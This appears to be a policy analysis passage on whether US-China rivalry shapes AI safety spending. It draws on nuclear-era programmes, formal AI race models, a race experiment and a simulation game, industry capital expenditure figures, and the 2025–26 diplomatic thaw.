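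Washington was withdrawing too. *Hill Withholds Funds for Work in Russia* (Reif, 2015) reported that Congress had voted that same month to withhold $92.3 million the Energy Department wanted for work in Russia. The same spending bill raised funding for American warhead work by about $406 million, to $8.2 billion, and added $32 million for radiation detectors in countries around Russia and in the Middle East. So even as cooperation with Russia broke down, Congress kept funding safety work that didn't need Moscow's permission.

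The Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* notes that the United States and Russia had finished substantial upgrades at warhead sites before Russia's defence ministry withdrew from the joint programme, but much of the planned training, testing and maintenance never happened. Security upgrades at eight Rosatom sites were also incomplete. Russia said it would pay for the remaining work, but Americans could no longer check much of it.

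### Fear of the weapon and fear of the rival

| Programme | Why the money came | Need for the rival's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vela | Test-ban talks and suspicion of secret Soviet tests | Little, except for on-site inspections |
| Warhead locks | Weak control of weapons at allied bases | None |
| ACDA | Hope of negotiations | None for research, essential for treaties |
| Nunn-Lugar | Soviet collapse and fear of theft | Essential |

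Spending on monitoring the rival was driven partly by fear of its intentions. Fear of the weapons themselves led to spending on locks at home and, once the Soviet state began to fail, on guards and fences abroad. Only the work abroad required tension to ease, because no government lets an enemy inspect its warhead stores. None of the four programmes began with a nuclear accident.

All four programmes won funding, so they make rivalry look better for safety than it was. Nuclear waste management fared much worse. During the Second World War, engineers at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, stored radioactive liquid in carbon-steel tanks meant as a short-term fix. Nobody returned to the problem for decades, and millions of gallons leaked. Schwartz writes that few senior officials felt comfortable raising such hazards while the weapons seemed crucial to relations with Moscow. When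 tension eased, the government began paying for cleanup on a large scale. In fiscal year 2008 it spent $8.3 billion on deferred environmental and health costs, more than it spent on threat reduction. Much of this money went on damage that earlier spending could have prevented.

The locks also reduced military readiness somewhat, but they cost little and a president supported them. Rivalry seems to have been most harmful to safety work that could slow production and had no powerful supporter.

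### Where the comparison with AI fails

The US government owned its nuclear weapons. It was the only lawful producer of plutonium for them and the only customer. It also reimbursed the contractors who ran its plants, so they risked little of their own capital. Kennedy could put a lock on every weapon in NATO by signing a memo and asking Congress for $23 million. American AI companies, by contrast, own their models and decide most of their own budgets. Even in its June 2026 order on assessing frontier models, the Trump administration only asked for their cooperation. So even if a thaw persuaded a president to favour safety, the companies might not change their budgets.

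People also understood the nuclear hazard much better than they understand the risks of AI. Wiesner could tell Kennedy what the locks would and would not do, what each option cost, and when workers would finish installing them. No one can give a comparable price and completion date for making an AI system reliably honest. An AI developer could double its safety budget and remain unsure how much risk it had removed. But experts misjudged some nuclear dangers too. Hanford officials insisted for years that leaking waste would take centuries to reach groundwater, when in fact it took decades.

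Another difference is that AI companies can gain customers by releasing a model before their competitors, whereas the contractors who ran the warhead plants could not earn more by getting a bomb into service first. Most of a leading American AI company's closest competitors are also American, so better relations with China would not remove the pressure to release first. In the nuclear programme, the air force and navy also competed for missions and aerospace companies lobbied for orders, but none of them could deploy a warhead without the government's approval.

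Commercial incentives can also support AI safety, which they did not do for warhead safety. A lock on a warhead did not make it more attractive to the government, its only customer, and generals feared that it would make the weapon less useful. Some AI safety work makes the product easier to sell, so developers have reason to pay for it even if Washington is not worried about China. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

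## Does rivalry lower the share of effort that goes to safety?

Race models are mathematical models in which competitors trade speed against safety. In most of them, stronger competition leads developers to take fewer precautions, but the size of the effect depends on quantities nobody has measured. The newest models concern companies rather than countries, and in those, easing tension between governments would leave most of the competition in place. Experiments and simulation games show how people behave in an artificial race, but not how companies set budgets.

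### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, wrote the best-known equations for an arms race in the first half of the twentieth century. In his model, each side raises its military spending in response to its rival's spending and to its own grievances, and lowers it because of the cost. For two similar sides that spend x and y:

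change in x per year = ky − ax + g

change in y per year = kx − ay + g

Here k is how strongly a side reacts to its rival's spending, and a is how strongly the cost of its own spending holds it back. (This a is unrelated to the one in the earlier equation.) The grievance term, g, covers hostility that would lead a side to arm even if its rival spent nothing. Spending settles where both changes are zero. For equal sides, this is at x = g/(a − k). If g is 50, a is 1 and k is 0.5, each side spends 100.

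Easing tension could lower k, how strongly each side reacts to the other, or g, the grievance between them. If k fell to 0.4, each side would spend 83. If g halved to 25 while k stayed at 0.5, each would spend 50. Changes in k matter most when k is almost as large as a, the restraint from cost. With g at 50, lowering k from 0.9 to 0.8 halves each side's spending from 500 to 250. If k equals or exceeds a, spending keeps growing.

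Both sides spend less even if only one side's grievance falls. If it falls from 50 to 25, that side's spending eventually drops from 100 to 67, and its rival's drops from 100 to 83 because the rival has less to react to. Spending takes time to adjust. If both grievances halved, each side's spending would fall from 100 to about 80 after one year, 68 after two, and eventually 50.

Richardson's equations treat increases and decreases alike, but American research budgets rose much faster than they fell, so the equations fit them poorly. The equations also need some adjustment for AI, because companies would build data centres for their customers even without a foreign rival. Suppose customers account for 40 of the 50 in g and hostility for the other 10. Ending the hostility would then lower spending from 100 to 80, not to zero.

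The model has only one kind of spending, so it can't show whether rivalry makes developers neglect safety. Testing that requires a model in which safety slows developers down.

### Enmity between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

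The payoffs to each team are:

- 1 if it wins and its AI works
- 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works.

Enmity (e) is how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gains e by owning it. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and those wins are now more dangerous. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

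s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.75, the risk drops to 33 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions. Lower enmity makes teams safer because they gain less by beating a rival, but a disaster is still as bad.

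More teams make this race more dangerous, because a team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does and so gives up less by being reckless. More information also makes it more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
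|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble on safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. This matters because a thaw might make rivals more open as well as less hostile. If two teams went from full enmity and no information to half the enmity and full information, the risk would fall only from 50 to 42 percent. More teams generally increase the risk, but they can reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win.

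How much enmity matters depends on µ, which measures how important capability is compared with taking risks. If µ is 2, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's take full precautions even at full enmity, so easing tension would not make them more careful. If they know both capabilities, the risk is 42 percent at full enmity and 23 percent at half that level. No one has measured µ for AI. The model also assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, whereas easing tension would mainly change how American and Chinese teams see each other. Its safety level measures precautions rather than spending. A team could take a precaution by testing a finished AI model for another month, which might add little to safety spending but cause a significant delay.

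### A race between companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) compares the speed that competing AI companies choose with the speed they would choose together. In the model, three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and services for customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent. Computing power doubles every six months, and more capable models speed up research.

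Two forces make the companies race. One is the contest for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the market. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one-third of the time when all three are level. The other force is an externality. A catastrophe at any of the companies would ruin all three, but each considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

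Gan measures these forces with a "hurdle", the reduction in danger that a company demands before it will accept one more month of delay. If a single rule bound all three companies, no one would gain or lose a lead, and the only cost of waiting would be that profits arrived later. The hurdle would then be 0.25 percent a month, the rate at which the companies discount future profits. For a racing company it is much higher:

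0.25 (later profits) + 0.50 (ignoring rivals' losses) + 7.5 (the contest) ≈ 8.3 percent a month

A racing company would therefore refuse a month's delay that cut the danger by 5 percent, even though the three companies would gladly accept it if they decided together. The table shows the outcomes for companies under different conditions.

| Condition | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
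|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest remains, but each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

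Under the common rule, capability research almost stops. Companies accept this partly because the model leaves out the revenue they would earn from customers along the way. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is easier to imagine, and it leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47 percent.

The 18-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research. He then set the value of a head start at the level that would make them do so. This method attributes to the contest whatever the other forces cannot explain, so the contest's large contribution to the hurdle follows mostly from his assumptions.

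How much the contest adds to the risk is also uncertain. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the companies first take into account all the risk they add, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, those shares fall to 69 and 20 percent, and the gap itself shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

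Below a probability of about 12 percent, the companies would go faster than the assumed pace even without a contest, so no value of a head start would make them choose it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, although the researchers were not asked to assume such rapid progress. The finding that companies race faster than they would jointly choose is much more robust than the estimates of 18 and 69 months.

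The model can't show whether rivalry lowers the safety share, because safety gets 5 percent of computing power under every condition. But the time available for safety work does change. Safety knowledge in the model grows by a fixed amount each month, so companies that take 69 months have almost four times as much of it at the end as companies that take 18. A race can therefore leave developers less prepared for each new level of capability without changing the share they spend on safety, and a budget figure wouldn't show the difference.

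Raising safety's share of effort helps less while the race continues. In Gan's model, when safety gets 25 percent of computing power at all three companies, the companies raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Real companies would be more reluctant to abandon paying customers, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would offset a bigger safety budget with more capability research.

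### If only governments reconcile

That hurdle doesn't depend on relations between Washington and Beijing. If the two governments reconciled but the companies' markets stayed the same, the three companies would still demand an 8.3 percent reduction in danger for each month of delay. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this model and covers restraint between countries in a separate paper.

A thaw could still affect the race if American companies see a Chinese developer as another contestant for the prize. Going from four contestants to three lengthens the period from about 15 months to 18 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 81 to 75 percent. This small change probably overstates the effect of a thaw, because the comparison removes the Chinese developer entirely. In a real thaw, it would keep competing for customers, and perhaps for more of them if trade barriers fell.

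The larger effect of a thaw could come through domestic rules, because it would weaken the argument of American opponents of regulation that it would let China pull ahead. Voluntary restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule. In the model, if one of the three companies cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Promises that let each company choose its own speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, do not slow the race in the model at all.

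If the companies all published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would also slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Foreign developers could read the findings too. A government that feared China less might object less to this, but companies would still want to keep their discoveries from each other.

Easing great-power tension could make it easier to stop a race between companies, but a government would still have to set a rule. Companies that had cited China when opposing such rules could then object for other reasons, such as cost.

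### When rivals can hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) argues that two companies may be able to slow down without a government. In its model, each company can change its speed at any moment, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed. Catastrophe becomes possible when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does.

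A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and the danger is constant once capabilities are ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how large that danger is:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies race.
- Between that level and (1 − g) × α, they may either race or pace.
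- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing can last and constant racing cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0. In the range between them, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither gains by pacing alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, a small difference but enough to keep the race going.

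In this range, each company's expectations of the other therefore determine the outcome. Easing tension might move two rivals from racing to pacing by convincing each that the other would reciprocate, even if what each stood to gain stayed the same. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though their model is of profit-maximising companies.

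If the players are countries, however, the same formula implies that a thaw could make restraint harder. Suppose better relations halve β, the harm each side suffers from the other's progress, from 1 to 0.5. The lower boundary then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At a danger of 0.6, both sides could have kept pacing before the thaw, but now they race, because both profit from progress and the other's progress now harms each side less. In the older model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, lower enmity never makes teams less safe, because only one team can win and enmity is a team's reason to beat the others.

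The two models also differ on openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that races secretly builds up a lead before its rival can respond. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so information only helps them decide when to gamble. Real developers can watch each other and change course, which makes the newer result more persuasive for a long race. The older one may be the better guide to the last weeks before a breakthrough, when there is no time left to respond.

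Faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the companies hold back at much lower levels of danger. Governments could fund such progress whether or not relations with China improve. But the companies in this model do not choose how much to spend on safety, so the model cannot help predict their safety budgets.

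*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that choose how to divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share of the pool goes to speed. This is the most direct theoretical support for the idea that competition lowers the safety share.

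When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would also hurt a company that had dropped out, so it might as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

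Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. When there are few, more resources can make the result safer, because the companies can do more safety work as well as move faster. When there are many, more resources make it more dangerous. Export controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies, so relaxing them as tension eases could raise or lower the risk.

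Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more optimistic than Gan about companies that act alone. In their model, a company that credibly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down. With Gan's baseline numbers, a small slowdown by one company has no effect on its rivals, and a different commercial prize could make them speed up. How rivals respond depends on how much more the winner gains than the losers, which nobody yet knows.

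Having more rivals is also different from having a more hostile rival. These company models are good evidence that market competition could reduce the safety share, but they don't include relations between governments. Only the enmity term in the 2013 model comes close, and applying it to a thaw means assuming that engineers and executives share their government's attitude toward the other country.

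### How people behave in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of this on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and had each play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

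A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. This is a lot of risk-taking, since someone in the 90 percent group who always chose Unsafe and won would lose everything nine times in ten. A planned comparison found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. People's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

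The 10 percent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The difference may partly reflect who took part, because the researchers added that group later and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

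A rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, and in the type of statistical model they had planned, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, a barely significant effect. But after a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, players who were further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

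Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much rivalry itself reduces safety. That would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone or lost nothing if a rival won. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt others.

The experiment's choices also differ from budget decisions. A participant had two minutes to pick Safe or Unsafe and could switch in the next round. A company decides how many safety researchers to hire and how much computing power to reserve for them, often months ahead, and can't easily reverse a layoff. It must answer to customers, regulators and its own staff. The experiment is some evidence that people match a rival's recklessness, but it can't be used to estimate how much a company would cut from its safety budget.

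### Role play with governments and companies

Unlike the experiment, the simulation game Intelligence Rising includes governments. Players act as the United States, China and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, and draws on the memories of the three people who led most of this work.

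The companies usually ended up in a race. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. If real companies do the same, their public statements are a poor guide to how much of their effort goes to safety, and an investigator would need figures for staff and computing power.

In these games, companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cooperation was difficult and usually came only when governments imposed it. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators came to think that success depended on an agreement that guaranteed the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Better relations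 helped safety in the games when they led to an agreement players could rely on.

The designers wanted the game to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it is unsurprising that races developed. The facilitators also described patterns from memory instead of counting how often each occurred. People tend to remember dramatic games, such as those that ended in war, better than games in which a company quietly kept paying for safety work.

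A game lasts less than five hours on average, and its players have no payroll or shareholders. They can neglect safety without losing customers who want a reliable product or researchers who would take years to replace. The risk of such losses might make real companies more careful than the players, but the fortune executives can make by winning might make them less careful. The games offer some evidence of what a company might do when a rival pulls ahead, but not of how much money it would move.

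## Who pays for AI capability work, and did the US-China thaw change it?

Private companies pay for most AI capability work, and they greatly increased their spending while US-China relations were improving. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to put $720 billion to $740 billion into capital expenditure that year, mostly for data centres and chips. The thaw did not visibly slow their spending, but it was limited and changed relations on AI less than on trade.

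### The main sources of money

The table gives recent figures for the largest sources of money for AI.

| Who pays | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion in capital expenditure | 2026, company guidance |
| 13 listed Chinese technology companies | $139 billion in AI infrastructure | 2026, forecast |
| Private investors in American AI | $285.9 billion | 2025 |
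| Private investors in Chinese AI | $12.4 billion | 2025 |
| US government, AI for science | More than $5 billion in commitments | Announced July 2026 |
| US military, drones and defences against them | $6.2 billion | Fiscal year 2027, Senate committee bill |
| China's state chip fund, third round | $47.5 billion | Raised in 2024 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four American companies' guidance. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese companies' total, which is an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group, and both figures for private investment. Other analysts' totals are similar. The ratings agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). It expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend more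 than $785 billion in 2026. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts a combined $957 billion for nine American and Chinese companies, more than twice their 2025 total, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Only part of these companies' capital expenditure goes to AI. Amazon, which also builds warehouses, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion. Cloud data centres also run ordinary websites and payroll systems. For China's Alibaba and Tencent, the commentator Pei Pei estimated in 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) that at least 80 percent of capital expenditure was directly related to AI. The totals also include computing power that developers use for safety testing, which companies do not report separately.

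The rows of the table also cannot be added together, because the same money can appear in more than one. Suppose investors give an AI laboratory $10 billion, and the laboratory uses it to rent computing power from a cloud company, which buys $10 billion of servers to meet the order. The rows would then add up to $20 billion, although only $10 billion of servers were bought. Such arrangements are common. Amazon, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents computing power from Amazon.

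The laboratories raise very large sums themselves. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to a $40 billion funding round led by Japan's SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round. They also earn revenue from customers. All of China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, which Rhodium puts at roughly a tenth of the combined revenue OpenAI and Anthropic report.

Chinese laboratories have much less money. Two of the five leading startups, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the valuation of a third, Moonshot, rose from $8 billion to $18 billion within months, according to Caixin Global (2026). But MiniMax's revenue in 2025 was only $79 million. The founder of DeepSeek, another of the five, said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

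Governments contribute far less than companies do. The US government's main civilian AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI in science. More than 15 federal agencies contribute to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). For military spending, this section counts the drone money in a bill that Congress has not enacted, as summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Some of the bill's $203 billion for research, development and testing would also pay for AI, but that total also covers aircraft, missiles and ships. Together, the Genesis Mission and the drone money equal about 1.5 percent of what the four largest companies expect to spend in 2026.

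The Chinese state has a bigger role. Its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund") has raised money for chipmakers and their suppliers in three rounds, of 138.7 billion yuan, 204 billion (2019) and 344 billion (2024), according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Even the largest round is a little over a third of what the 13 listed companies expect to spend in 2026, and the fund invests its money over several years. But the state also influences private budgets through the banks it controls and the venture funds it backs. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) lists both among the main sources of Chinese AI finance.

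### How much of the spending is rivalry-linked?

Executives give investors commercial reasons for building data centres. In October 2026 Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and described AI as "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Meta said that Muse, its personal AI agent, needed a lot of computing power but would become highly profitable. The Amazon and Google statements that Fitzgerald quotes do not mention China. Alibaba told its shareholders that it was investing to meet strong and growing customer demand.

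The same industry talks about China when it addresses the American government. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that whichever country's technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the race between the United States and China. That October, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It warned that China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51.

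Companies give each audience the argument most likely to persuade it, so neither set of statements is neutral. The statements to investors are probably the better guide to why companies spend, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about demand, while a warning about losing to China is hard to prove wrong. But an executive who also wanted to help the United States beat China would have little reason to tell shareholders, since patriotism gives them no reason to expect a return.

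Policy is firmer evidence than speeches, because rivalry can raise spending through government only if the government acts. Defence contracts with the laboratories are small. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum total, $800 million, is about 0.1 percent of one year's capital expenditure by the four largest spenders.

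Faster permits could matter more. Also in July 2025, Trump published an AI plan called "Winning the Race" and ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Delays do hold back spending. In October, Microsoft lowered its expected capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. But developers would want faster permits even if China had no AI industry, and Trump, who likes big construction projects, might have granted them anyway.

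Subsidies have gone mainly to chip factories. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion for them, and lawmakers in both parties cited competition with China. This money is clearly tied to the rivalry, but little of it appears in the cloud companies' budgets. It affects AI by making the supply of chips more secure over many years.

The clearest effect of export controls has been on where Chinese companies spend their money. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by at least 25 percent. It gave a larger share to domestic AI chips, both to reduce geopolitical risk and because Beijing had asked companies to buy them, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). In December 2026, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported that the three companies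 were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Rivalry better explains whose chips these companies buy than how much they spend in total.

Most American capability spending therefore looks commercial, with a small part depending directly on the government. If officials stopped treating AI as a race, companies might face slower permits and stricter rules, and it is harder to measure how they would respond.

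### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as the best American models. The company had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. On 26 January Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested heavily in American AI, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump said the release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

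Investors sold Nvidia's shares because DeepSeek seemed to have shown that good AI needed fewer chips. That would be a reason to spend less, whereas Congress had reacted to Sputnik in 1957 by spending more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued instead that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it. A rival's success can therefore change AI budgets by revealing a cheaper method as well as by causing alarm.

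The large American companies did not cut their budgets. On 3 January, Microsoft said it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in the fiscal year ending that June. On 24 January, before the fall in share prices, Meta announced $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025. In early February, Google announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. These plans total almost $320 billion, compared with the roughly $250 billion of capital expenditure that Fitzgerald's figures imply for 2024.

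It is hard to attribute the increase to DeepSeek, because Microsoft's plan came before R1 and companies usually prepare a year's budget months in advance. Spending later rose far above the plans. By the third quarter of 2025, the four companies were spending about $114 billion a quarter, an annual rate of more than $450 billion. Fear of China could have contributed, but demand for AI was also growing rapidly, and executives were talking to shareholders about customers.

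The American government's response was also small compared with 1957. The administration produced a plan and faster permits, but no new agency with a budget like NASA's. Trump presented Stargate, a private project to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI, at the White House on 21 January, the day after DeepSeek released R1. Its backers must have planned it before the release, though people sometimes describe it as a response to DeepSeek.

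DeepSeek may have had more effect on budgets in China, where companies could build on its success. Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected China's technology giants and the three big telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, about 58 percent more than the year before. Chinese companies still thought they needed large data centres, despite DeepSeek's low costs. Pei notes that DeepSeek itself began building one as soon as it had raised money.

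The Big Fund's history is a closer parallel to Sputnik, because its second and third rounds, each larger than the one before, followed achievements by foreign companies. ChinaTalk links the second round to China's "AlphaGo moment", when a program from Google's DeepMind beat the best human players of the board game Go, and the third to the launch of ChatGPT. But Washington had also restricted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and China's access to advanced chips in 2022. Beijing may have been responding to those restrictions at least as much as to progress in AI.

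### How the thaw developed

The thaw followed a trade war. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on most of each other's goods above 100 percent, then paused the highest ones in May. Tension rose again in October, when China tightened its controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended its newest rare-earth controls for a year. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

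The US and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026. On 14 and 15 May they held talks in Beijing, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by stability. In her comparison, Washington presented a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine for the whole relationship. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and judged that strategic competition had not changed.

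AI became a more prominent subject over the summer. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead (Asia Times, 2026). Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Then, before the presidents met in Washington, American officials announced plans for an AI incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

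The September summit produced no formal AI agreement, but both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to improve military crisis communications and extended the trade truce by two months.

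On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI channel should let either side quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

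Like the hotline of 1963, such a channel costs very little and requires neither side to limit what it builds. It could prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, but there is no obvious way for it to change a company's budget.

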